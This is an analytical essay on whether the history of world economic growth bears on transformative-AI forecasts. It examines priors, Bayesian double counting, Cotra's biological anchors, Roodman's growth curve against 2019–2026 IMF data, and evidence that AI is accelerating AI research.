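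The arithmetic is right, and the conclusion hardly depends on the exact inputs. At 2% a year, output grows tenfold every 116 years, so if people could use only a thousandth of those atoms, they would reach the same limit about 350 years sooner. MacAskill makes a similar calculation for 10,000 years of growth and gets 10^19 present-day economies per atom. Karnofsky's count of atoms gives a figure closer to 10^16, but this makes no practical difference.

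The table shows how long other growth rates could last before there was one present-day world economy for each of 10^70 atoms.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 32,000 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 8,100 years |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 6,500 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 610 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 230 years |
| about 400,000% | 1 month | 19 years |

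Energy could run short much sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use, growing by 2.3% a year, would equal the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500.

So growth at today's rate has to end, and Karnofsky describes three ways it could. In stagnation, growth slows down or stops. In an explosion, it speeds up until it hits the limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe destroys so much that civilisation never regains today's level of growth. Whichever happens, this is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, unless the economy repeatedly shrinks and regrows.

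### Whether value needs atoms

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that economic value requires physical matter. Hanson made the argument first, imagining an economy that doubles every 15 years for 10,000 years. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009) responds by imagining a universe that contains one person and one extremely good virtual reality machine, in which that person is a god. That person could be unimaginably well off without using many atoms.

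Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that this is possible in theory and tries to show how strange it would be. Suppose that the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person who felt that way every second for a year. Growth of 2% would pass that total in a little over 9,100 years. For that growth to continue another 1,200 years, each of those people's years would have to become about 20 billion times better.

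He also says that if one experience were worth 10^71 times the world's yearly output, a person who didn't mind risk should accept almost certain death for a one in 10^71 chance of having it. *This Can Go On, pt. 2*, a reply to Karnofsky, objects that money doesn't measure happiness in this way. Average income in the United States is about 50 times what it was in the Roman Empire, but hardly anyone would accept a 98% chance of death to avoid living as an average Roman. This is a good objection to the gamble, because a much larger economy need not make anyone's life proportionally better.

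It weakens the rest of the case less. Karnofsky says he never meant to prove 10,000 years of 2% growth impossible. He asks why anyone should expect a trend only a couple of hundred years old to last that long, and the possibility of very valuable virtual worlds is not a reason to expect it.

### A limit thousands of years away

The limit is so distant that it is very weak evidence about this century. If the economy grew by 2% a year from now until 2100, it would be about 4.3 times its present size, still far short of one economy per atom. Someone who knew only that this growth had to end within 82 centuries, and thought each century equally likely to contain the end, would give this one a chance of about 1.2%. That 1.2% would include stagnation and collapse as well as explosion.

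The short history of modern growth is a better reason to expect a change soon. Under Laplace's rule of succession, something that has happened N times in a row has an (N + 1)/(N + 2) chance of happening again. Two centuries of modern growth therefore give a 75% chance of a third and a 25% chance that the pattern breaks. Applying the rule to 200 separate years instead gives a 33% chance of a break within the next hundred. The rule is crude, but it shows that the galaxy's limit on growth adds almost nothing to the case for a change soon, since the 25% would be the same without any limit.

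Neither calculation shows which way growth would change, and stagnation fits the anomaly at least as well as explosive growth does. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's calculation about atoms in support of near-zero growth. A sceptic could accept every number in *This Can't Go On* and still conclude that growth peaked in the twentieth century, with slowing population growth and harder research as the explanation.

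Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely outcome, because his long chart shows growth accelerating. But that reasoning depends on whether the acceleration is over, and the limit is no evidence either way. He admits that the charts don't suggest collapse either, and includes it because of dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Growth could also slow more gently, as in the "simmer" scenario in *This Can Go On, pt. 1*, where it falls to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year and stays there for 25,000 years, until people can reach another galaxy. A limit of one present-day economy per atom would allow average growth of about 0.65% a year over that time, so these rates stay below it. At 0.2%, the economy would double about every 350 years, and the post suggests that a technology as important as the computer might appear every 500 years. Karnofsky could count this as stagnation,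 since his definition includes growth that only slows. But a world that changes steadily for thousands of years is very different from one that has stopped developing, and no single century would stand out.

The anomaly argument removes one reason for a sceptical prior about transformative AI, the belief that growth of a few per cent a year is the normal state of the world. Growth was below 0.2% a year over most of recorded history, so the steady growth that makes an explosion seem absurd is itself a large departure from the past.

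### The burden of proof

In August 2021, Karnofsky turned this into a general argument about how much evidence a forecast of transformative AI needs. He starts with the number of centuries humans have existed, which is between 500 and 50,000, depending on the definition of a human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior probability that any given century is the most important is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below one in 10 million.

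Karnofsky argues that these figures are too low because centuries aren't interchangeable. For most of the human past, populations were tiny and technology hardly improved. And if civilisation has billions of years ahead of it, people alive now are among the first, when its course could still be open. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance to the launch of a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years, which averages about one in 1,000 per century.

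MacAskill reaches the same figure in his forum post after allowing for how special the present looks. He and Karnofsky disagree much less about the starting point than about how far evidence on AI can move someone from it. Karnofsky puts the probability that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15–30%. He describes the gap between the starting figure and his estimate as roughly a hundredfold, though it is strictly 150- to 300-fold, and accepts that he has to justify it.

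Part of his justification is that serious work on AI began only in 1956, so the effort of the coming decades could be large compared with all the effort so far. If people had been trying and failing to build such systems for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. An earlier report by Davidson turned this into a prior by imagining someone cut off from the world since 1956 who learns each year only how long people have been trying, how much they have invested and whether they have succeeded. Using that information as of 2021, the report's best guess for the probability of human-level AI was 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5–35% for 2100.

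This supports a prior of 10% or more much better than economic growth does, because it is about attempts to build AI. Its weakness is that a short record of failure is compatible with a problem that takes thousands of years to solve. But it doesn't use the growth record, so a reader could accept it without considering the previous ten thousand years.

More generally, Karnofsky also distrusts any way of thinking that would reliably lead the people who do live in the most important century to deny it. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because a rule that gives every century a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important will mislead people in only one century out of 1,000. The rule is a problem only if it also stops people from responding to strong evidence.

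### Ignorance and the experts

Davidson has a more modest answer to the sceptic, which he calls the ignorance story: since nobody fully understands why growth rose in the past, nobody should rule out another rise. Ruling one out requires rejecting every theory on which explosive growth is plausible. That takes confidence about the causes of growth, which someone who distrusts growth models doesn't have.

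The economists surveyed about growth to 2100 seem to disagree. Their mean forecast was 2.1% a year, and Davidson notes that their answers fit bell curves that would put the chance of explosive growth far below 1%. The standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, so growth of 30% a year would be about 25 standard deviations above the mean.

Apart from the survey not mentioning AI or earlier growth, he gives two reasons not to treat this as conclusive. First, most of these economists don't specialise in long-run forecasting, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Second, the survey didn't include questions about outcomes they thought were less than 10% likely, so the tiny probabilities come from the shape of the fitted curves rather than from the economists' answers.

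The survey also asked about average growth, which can hide a late period of very fast growth. Suppose output per person grew by 2% a year for 71 years and then by 30% a year for nine. The average over the 80 years would be 4.8%, just under the 5% limit that every expert thought 90% likely to hold. Probably few of them had such a path in mind. The survey is still good evidence about what economists expect if the world goes on much as before, but it is weak evidence about whether the world will go on that way.

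Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, ends up close to the ignorance story. He is unsure whether growth will soon accelerate again, and he thinks decades of slower growth should raise the probability of stagnation. But in his view, adding unexplained revolutions to a model of history only makes it less predictive, until it implies only that acceleration sometimes happens and might happen soon. That conclusion would also hold if the past consisted of separate growth modes.

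Ignorance is a good reason not to give explosive growth a probability of one in a million, but it is an equally good reason not to dismiss a century of stagnation. It also gives no basis for choosing between 3% and 30%. Davidson's own estimate of about 30% rests instead on his views about AI and growth theory.

### Does a wild time make wild claims likelier?

Critics of the series have objected to its emphasis on the strangeness of the present. The series repeatedly describes its own claims as wild, then points out that the times are wild too. The critics think this can make readers more receptive without giving them a reason to believe the claims. The argument requires showing that transformative AI is more probable in a century of fast growth than in other centuries, and they don't find that step in the series.

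MacAskill's point about inventions is one way to supply the missing step. A century of 2% growth contains nearly three doublings of output, almost as many as the world economy managed between 1 CE and 1820. If the chance of a critical invention depends on how much the economy develops rather than on how many years pass, a modern century is as likely to produce one as many ancient centuries combined. But the next century of 2% growth would be just as likely to produce one as this century, and 82 such centuries would fit under the limit. This reply therefore gives a probability of about 1.2% per century again, which is higher than the sceptic's figure but far below Karnofsky's.

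Another complaint is that general uncertainty can't support a particular date. Karnofsky argues that people should be quite open to revolutionary changes over several decades, and that forecasts can therefore be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork. But being open to surprises also means being open to AI arriving in 300 years or never. The critics are right about this, because uncertainty spreads probability over more dates, and only evidence about AI can concentrate it on the next few decades.

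Some readers also thought the series blurred two claims, that transformative AI will arrive this century and that this century is the most important of all, but Karnofsky gives them separate probabilities. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100 at two in three. If it does, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable galactic civilisation. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 17%. The growth record is mostly relevant to the first probability, and a reader can accept that one while rejecting the other two.

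Others compared the series to the many religious movements that expected the world to be transformed within their lifetimes. Karnofsky answers a similar charge, that people always claim their own cause is hugely important, by asking whether the arguments are better this time. That is the right test, but passing it requires good arguments about AI itself, not just evidence that the economy is growing unusually fast.

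### Replacing a prior of 0.1% with one of 10%

The choice of prior matters a great deal. Suppose one person starts with a 0.1% probability of transformative AI this century, another starts with 10%, and both see the same evidence about AI, with a Bayes factor of 10. To update, each converts the probability to odds, multiplies by the Bayes factor and converts back. The first person's odds go from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, or about 1%, while the second person's go from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, or about 53%.

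| Bayes factor of the evidence about AI | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 53% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99% |

Given moderately strong evidence, someone who starts with a 0.1% prior still considers transformative AI very unlikely, while someone who starts with a much higher prior thinks it more likely than not. Karnofsky spends so much effort on the burden of proof because ordinary evidence can persuade readers once they give up the 0.1% prior.

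But moving from 0.1% to 10% is equivalent to a Bayes factor of 111, which is more than MacAskill's threshold for decisive evidence. The growth record can't provide evidence that strong, because it would look much the same in a world heading for stagnation. It can show that someone chose 0.1% for a bad reason, such as the belief that the economy has always grown at a few per cent a year. That person should then choose a new prior, but the growth record doesn't establish that it should be 10%.

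They might reasonably settle on a prior of 1.2%, from dividing the remaining time into 82 centuries, and generously assign all of it to an AI-driven explosion. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 would then raise this to about 11%, and a factor of 100 would raise it to about 55%.

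## Whether the growth evidence is counted twice

Multiplying a prior by several Bayes factors gives the right answer only if it counts each piece of evidence once. Karnofsky's case draws on a growth curve, a theory of growth, a forecast based on computation, a prior based on the history of AI research and a survey of AI researchers. If some of these repeat evidence already in the others, a reader who treats them all as separate evidence will be too confident.

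### What a mistake costs

Two findings about a claim are independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. Independent findings still tend to agree, because both depend on whether the claim is true. If two newspapers print the same agency's weather forecast, their forecasts are not independent, so reading the second should not make you more confident that it will rain.

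Suppose someone starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A finding that triples the odds makes them 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, independent finding that also triples them makes them 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the second finding is only the first in another form, the odds should stay at 3 to 9, or 25%. Someone who treated four versions of one finding as independent would go from 10% to 90%.

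Partial overlap is more common. In general, you multiply the odds by the factor for the first finding, then by the factor the second has once you know the first. If the second finding would triple the odds by itself but raises them by only half once you know the first, the odds become 4.5 to 9, a probability of 33%.

### The curve and the theory

The clearest overlap is between Roodman's curve and the ideas feedback loop. Davidson counts the feedback theory's apparent good fit to the long-run GWP data in its favour. But economists developed the theory to explain the acceleration in that data, so anyone who had seen the curve would expect a good fit. The theory has some separate support, such as Kremer's comparison of isolated regions, which uses differences between places instead of changes over time.

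Davidson's three arguments for explosive growth also overlap. The arguments from ancient history and from modern growth models both depend, as he says, on increasing returns to inputs that grow when output is reinvested. The argument from ignorance uses the same historical rise in growth as the argument from ancient history, so both would be weaker if the ancient record turned out to be badly wrong.

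Karnofsky's discussion of the burden of proof carries a similar risk of double counting. The angles he lists include how unlikely any given century is to be the most important, how short the history of AI research is, and how growth has changed. But his reasons for thinking this century is special include the economy's enormous recent growth and the recent start of AI research. Someone who raised their prior once for each angle would count both facts twice. Karnofsky himself points out the overlap with growth, and he groups Roodman's and Davidson's growth reports as one angle.

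### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's forecast seems to overlap with the growth argument in two ways, but neither changes her dates much. She defines transformative AI by its effect on GWP, and she uses economic growth to estimate how much people could spend on computation.

In her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She uses six biological reference points, or anchors. The table gives the estimates and weights from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her method. The "horizon" is roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse.

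| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, horizon of weeks to years | 10^37 | 20% |
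| All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. None of the anchors uses economic history. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI, since they largely determine the forecast.

However, the definition means that Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts can both be wrong for the same reason, even without sharing any data. Cotra has to assume that a model with roughly the abilities of a brain would make growth about ten times faster. If bottlenecks prevent that, her forecast fails by her own definition, and Davidson's forecast of explosive growth fails too.

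Economic growth enters Cotra's forecast through the budget for training runs. Cotra assumes that the most expensive run will cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost will double every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy. After that, spending grows with the economy, at 3% a year. American output was about $21 trillion in 2020, so spending would reach the limit around 2042. Until then, the size of the economy doesn't affect spending.

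By 2050, 25 years of 3% growth would have made the limit about twice as high as it would be without growth. Chip prices halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the computation needed about as often, so in this model doubling the budget is equivalent to only about 15 months of progress. Cotra's median would hardly move if the economy stopped growing. She also assumes steady 3% growth, so her estimate doesn't include Roodman's acceleration.

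Other inputs matter far more. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares her figures for chip prices, spending and algorithms with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Putting the tournament's figures into her model moves the median from about 2050 to about 2090. A commenter who prefers a different estimate of the computation needed gets a median of about 2030.

### The prior and the survey

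Davidson's prior of 20% for human-level AI by 2100 comes from his earlier report, *Semi-informative Priors*, and rests mainly on how long and how hard people have tried to build such AI. But Davidson also uses historical reference classes, including technologies that transformed society, to estimate how likely success was at the start. Any list of such technologies has to include farming and industry, which are also the two great accelerations in the growth record.

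Davidson's measure of effort creates another overlap. By default, he counts effort from 1956. Karnofsky notes that the start date matters less than one might think, because even if people had implicitly been trying for 10,000 years, the coming decades would contain a large share of all the research and computation. This is true only because research has expanded so much, and that expansion is part of what the growth theory is meant to explain. Computation is also Cotra's main variable, so the same growth in spending on chips raises both her forecast and Davidson's prior.

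The survey is further removed from the growth record, since it seems unlikely that many of the AI researchers who answered it had ancient economic output in mind. It dates from 2017 at the latest, three years before Roodman and Cotra published, so the researchers can't have been repeating those reports. But they had probably seen some of the same AI progress that Cotra later extrapolated, so the survey and her forecast aren't fully independent.

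### One employer

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to write her report. Her project came out of discussions with two of the organisation's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Christiano also defended continuous acceleration against Garfinkel. Karnofsky prompted Davidson's work on growth, Cotra guided it throughout, and Roodman and Garfinkel reviewed drafts.

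Colleagues can still produce independent findings, because facts such as chip prices don't depend on who looks them up. But they are more likely to share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. Their employer also influences which evidence exists by choosing which questions to study.

Outside review reduces this problem. Karnofsky says in *AI Timelines* that machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's report on growth, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty reviewed his report on priors. Roodman's report had no such review, but Davidson's growth report uses much of its analysis and was reviewed. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points.

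A shared bias could also have made the dates too late. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* asks for evidence on whether anyone with substantially shorter timelines than the organisation's, or much greater fear of AI, had real power over its funding before ChatGPT came out. The post doesn't prove that dissenters lacked influence, but the dissent it describes pointed to earlier dates.

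### Separate data, borrowed conclusions

The strongest case for treating the two forecasts as independent is that they use different data. Roodman's GWP series includes no data on AI or computers, and an error in his figures for ancient populations or the Black Death can't change Cotra's forecast, which draws on trends in chip prices. So it looks impressive that his median is 2047 and hers is about 2050.

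The agreement would be stronger evidence if either date were less uncertain, because estimates this uncertain will sometimes be close by chance. The four versions of Roodman's sample give medians from 2041 to 2073, Davidson's alternative gives 2082, and reasonable changes to Cotra's inputs give dates anywhere from 2030 to 2090.

Cotra's and Roodman's forecasts no longer agree. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains that Cotra expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms became three times as efficient each year, compared with the roughly 1.3 times she expected. With corrected figures, a 2023 version of the model by Davidson gives a forecast of 2030. The correction moved an AI forecast by more than a decade without changing any number in Roodman's series,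 which is good evidence that the two forecasts use different data.

The growth data are evidence about AI only through Davidson's argument that AI could restart the acceleration of growth by replacing people, and that argument gives no date for such AI. Trammell and Korinek likewise work out what would happen to growth if machines did all the work, but not when that would happen. Any date therefore has to come from a forecast of AI.

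This makes it easy to count the AI forecast twice. Suppose someone accepts Cotra's 80% probability of transformative AI by 2100 (meaning here AI with the necessary abilities) and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it would cause explosive growth. Leaving aside other causes, they should give explosive growth about a 27% chance. If they then cite that 27% as economic evidence for transformative AI, they are using Cotra's 80% a second time. Davidson's own figure of about 30% for explosive growth also includes his views on when AI will arrive. And when Karnofsky suggests that the missing acceleration is a blip that new technology will soon end, his timing has to come from AI forecasts.

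Growth economics does contribute something of its own, because it could have ruled out Cotra's forecast, and Davidson found that it didn't.

How much passing this test supports her forecast depends on how likely the forecast was to pass if it was wrong. Suppose economics would almost never rule out transformative AI if it was coming, but growth is so poorly understood that economics would also fail to rule it out 80% of the time if it wasn't. Passing the test then multiplies the odds that it is coming by about 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would raise a probability of 50% to 56%.

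### How Karnofsky got his numbers

Karnofsky gives his own probabilities next to those from each of the reports.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Growth record | none | none | none |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about two in three |

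Some survey questions, which were put to a minority of the researchers, produced much later dates. On the growth record, Karnofsky cites only Roodman's projection of explosive growth by 2043–2065 and Davidson's conclusion that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. He lists both under the burden of proof, along with Davidson's prior, and treats only the survey and Cotra's biological anchors as probability estimates.

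He doesn't give a formula for combining them, but his numbers can be explained without giving the growth trend any weight. For 2100, the survey and the anchors average 75%. Weighting that average at 85% and Davidson's prior at 15% gives 67%, almost exactly his figure. There is no sign that he calculated it this way, and other weights could give the same result.

Karnofsky can't have multiplied the reports together as independent evidence either. Starting from Davidson's 20%, reaching the survey's 70% takes a Bayes factor of about 9, and reaching Cotra's 80% takes a factor of 16. Applying both factors would give 97%. Karnofsky's estimate is lower than both the survey's and Cotra's, so he seems to have done something closer to averaging. Double counting does less harm in an average, because a repeated source gets too much weight but can't raise the result above the highest estimate.

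The same evidence can also be counted twice through other people's judgement, which is harder to see. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky calls Cotra's method "the biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines, which implies that he also gives weight to the judgement of people he trusts. If some of those people formed their views from the same reports, the reports affect his estimate again through them, and outsiders could not tell by how much.

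*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check, found his probabilities reasonable in light of the reports. This supports his reading of the reports but adds no independent evidence about AI, since the reviewers started from the same ones. 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* divides the evidence in a similar way. It uses economic growth to argue that the present is unusual, and uses computing power and expert forecasts to argue for a better than 50% chance that the technologies Karnofsky describes arrive within our lifetimes.

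### Which version of the argument suffers

The strong version, which treats 2047 as a forecast, needs the growth trend to be independent evidence for the middle of the century. Suppose someone reaches 50% from evidence about AI, then triples the odds because of the growth curve, which brings them to 75%. If the curve's independent evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.25, as in the earlier illustration, they should be at 56%. The rest of the increase comes from treating an assumption about AI as if economic history had confirmed it.

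The weak version only answers a sceptic, which takes one look at the growth record and doesn't require multiplying probabilities. Roodman, Davidson and Karnofsky repeat the same fact, which doesn't strengthen the answer but doesn't make it wrong either.

Someone can still count the growth record twice afterwards. They might use it to justify replacing a prior of 0.1% with one of 10%, and then use it again as evidence to go from 10% to 25%. Or they might start with Davidson's 20%, which already doesn't assume that steady growth rules AI out, and raise it because growth hasn't always been steady. In both cases they should leave the growth record out of the second step.

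### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on timelines makes little use of the growth trend. The Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's forecast explains the forecast's errors entirely in terms of computation, spending and algorithms. *My AI Opinions* (2026), a forecast from the same blog, also considers how long AI would take to spread through society after its release, and gives a 50% chance of less than ten years. It does use the outside view, but as a reason to expect later dates.

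Economists now usually reason from AI to growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of such forecasts, includes a 2024 study by Korinek and Suh. In a scenario that assumes full automation within 20 years, they project that growth rises to about 18% a year. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) start from three possible paths for AI up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, it does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year, which is still below Cotra's threshold of 20–30%.

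Some of this work does use long-run growth, but for a different purpose. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses projected GWP growth to estimate how much people could invest in training AI, much as Cotra did. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* uses the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, so that a country with twice the output grows twice as fast and reaches infinity in half the time. It examines which country would pull ahead under such growth and does not estimate when AI will arrive.

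The weak version also has fewer doubters than it once did. In the first post of her Substack, Helen Toner recalls that it used to be bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might arrive before 2050. She cites a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

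## Growth and AI since 2019 set against the projection

Roodman fitted his curve to data ending in 2019, so later data can test whether world output has followed it. The years since 2019 also help show whether transformative AI looks more plausible than it did in 2020, which could be true even if output growth has not been unusual.

### Output since 2019

If B is 0.55 and the explosion comes in 2047, output in 2026 should be 69% above its 2019 level ((28/21)^(1/0.55) = 1.69) and growing at nearly 9% a year. The table compares that path with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Statistical Appendix*, published in April 2026. Neither the IMF nor Roodman has made this comparison, which uses the smooth hyperbola, without shocks or depreciation. The last column gives the new explosion date implied by each year's actual output if the curve is held fixed. The 2026 figures are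 forecasts.

| Year | Actual growth | Growth on the curve | Actual output (2019 = 100) | Output on the curve | Implied explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | | 100 | 100 | 2047.0 |
| 2020 | −2.7% | 6.8% | 97 | 107 | 2048.4 |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 7.1% | 104 | 114 | 2048.4 |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 7.4% | 108 | 123 | 2048.9 |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 7.7% | 111 | 132 | 2049.4 |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 8.0% | 115 | 143 | 2049.9 |
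| 2025 | 3.4% | 8.4% | 119 | 155 | 2050.4 |
| 2026 | 3.1% | 8.8% | 123 | 169 | 2051.0 |

World output is about 23% above its 2019 level, compared with the 69% projected. The projected curve passed 23% in 2022, so the world economy is four years behind it. If the curve is shifted later by those four years, it reaches infinity in 2051.

These growth rates weight countries by their output at purchasing power parity, as Roodman's series does. At market exchange rates, which give poorer and faster-growing countries less weight, output is 19% above 2019, and the date moves back by about another five months. The IMF's October outlook changes almost nothing. It puts growth at 3.5% for 2025 and still at 3.1% for 2026, according to a Chinese news report, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026). ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) calls that rate "still sluggish".

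The pandemic explains very little of the shortfall, because the rebound in 2021 made up most of the loss. If output had grown by 3% in both 2020 and 2021, it would now be about 25% above its 2019 level, and the implied date would be only about four months earlier. Even 2021's growth of 6.7% was barely enough to stop the date from moving.

### How fast the date recedes

At its present size, the economy would have to grow by about 7.3% a year to keep the explosion in 2051. If it grows more slowly, the date slips by

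1 − (actual growth / growth on the curve)

of a year, every year. With growth of 3%, that is about 0.6 of a year, or seven months. The slippage gets worse if growth stays put, because the curve demands faster growth as the economy gets bigger. If the world grew by 3% a year until 2047, the curve would by then put the explosion in about 2065.

This calculation favors the curve because it uses only the size of the economy and ignores the actual growth rate. It also holds B fixed, whereas a new fit to the data would change it. The observations for 2010 and 2019 moved Roodman's median by 16 years, so adding one for 2026 might well move it by more than four years. Roodman did not make this update when he reposted the paper in May 2026.

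The IMF expects growth of 3.1% in 2031. On the original curve, growth in that year would be about 11%.

### What seven years can test

Roodman's model includes random shocks large enough for output to fall well below its projection. Starting from 2019, his fitted equation gives roughly a one in six chance that output in 2026 would be as low as it is, or lower, using a normal approximation to the Feller process. That probability is not low enough to reject the model on its own. But the shortfall extends a run, since output was also below the model's predictions in all four observations from 1990 to 2019.

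A comparison with a rival forecast is more damaging to Roodman's equation. Suppose someone in 2019 had expected growth to continue at 3% a year, allowing for the seven-year total to be 5% too high or too low. That forecast would have assigned the actual outcome about ten times the probability that Roodman's equation did, because it concentrated probability near what happened, while his equation spread it very widely. A reader who gave the two forecasts equal odds in 2019 should now give Roodman's equation about one chance in eleven.

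That result is evidence against the equation's jump to 7% growth, but not against every kind of acceleration. Davidson's alternative projection starts from the actual growth rate, which then rises by about 40% each time output doubles. World output has grown by only 0.3 doublings since 2019, so under this projection the growth rate should have risen by about a tenth, for example from 3% to 3.3%. A pandemic and a few revisions to the statistics could easily hide a change that small.

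Seven years of ordinary growth can hardly test the looser, "directional" reading that Roodman also offers, since it has no date.

### Where faster growth would show first

The effects of AI would probably reach world output last. If AI drives growth through the ideas feedback loop, it should first speed up AI research, then increase AI companies' sales and investment, and then raise productivity in the countries that use AI most.

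Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that sales of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Frontier AI is the sort of small, fast-growing sector that Hanson and Christiano suggested watching for.

Part of the acceleration may come from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Todd notes that OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with 90% of sales and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined sales grow about fourfold in the first year, fivefold in the second and nearly sevenfold in the third, though neither company has sped up. Hanson's growth modes work the same way. Whether the industry keeps accelerating then depends on whether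 Anthropic can maintain its pace once it makes most of the sales, which Todd considers the crucial question.

Growth like this will soon show up in the national accounts if it continues. The IMF puts world output at $126 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, so an industry with sales of $126 billion would equal 0.1% of that. If those sales grew eightfold every year, they would match today's entire world economy in about three years and four months. At fourfold a year, they would take about five years. Sales overstate what an industry adds to output because they include what it buys from others, but at these growth rates, correcting for this would delay the result only a little. So either AI sales growth will slow sharply within a few years, as usually happens in a young industry, or world output will grow faster.

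AI investment is already visible in the economic data, though less so than the talk about it might suggest. In April the IMF forecast that American fixed investment would grow by 3.8% in 2026, faster than the economy's 2.3% but slower than the 5% of 2018. The effect is clearer in the countries that supply the hardware. The IMF now expects South Korea to grow by 3.3% this year, up from 1.0% in 2025, because of foreign demand for its semiconductors. Data centres are also lifting growth in several South-East Asian economies.

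But building a data centre adds to output just as building a hotel does, even if nobody ever does anything useful in it. The IMF calls AI investment a positive demand shock for now, and says it is not yet clear whether it will raise productivity and so become a supply shock. It also warns that investors could quickly cut their spending if they lose faith in AI's profits. The kind of explosion Davidson describes requires growth on the supply side, with machines producing enough to pay for more machines.

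There isn't much sign of accelerating growth in the richest countries. American growth was 2.9% in 2023, 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, and advanced economies as a group have grown by less than 2% a year since 2023. The IMF lists strong productivity as one of the factors supporting American growth, along with consumer spending, fiscal policy, easy financial conditions and technology investment. With so many factors behind growth of 2.3%, AI can't be contributing very much yet.

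Davidson's mechanism requires machines to replace people, so labour-market evidence is also relevant. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues review this evidence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) and find it mixed. In the US occupations most exposed to generative AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was not linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Wages in exposed American sectors have not fallen.

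Growth in the richest countries is still not speeding up. In 2021, the same lack of acceleration made Karnofsky especially doubtful of dates up to 2036, which was then fifteen years away and is now ten.

### AI research at Anthropic

The evidence from AI research looks very different. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, a leading developer. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on internal data about models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the comparison behind this estimate, which is that the company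 had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years up to October 2025.

METR confidently rules out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

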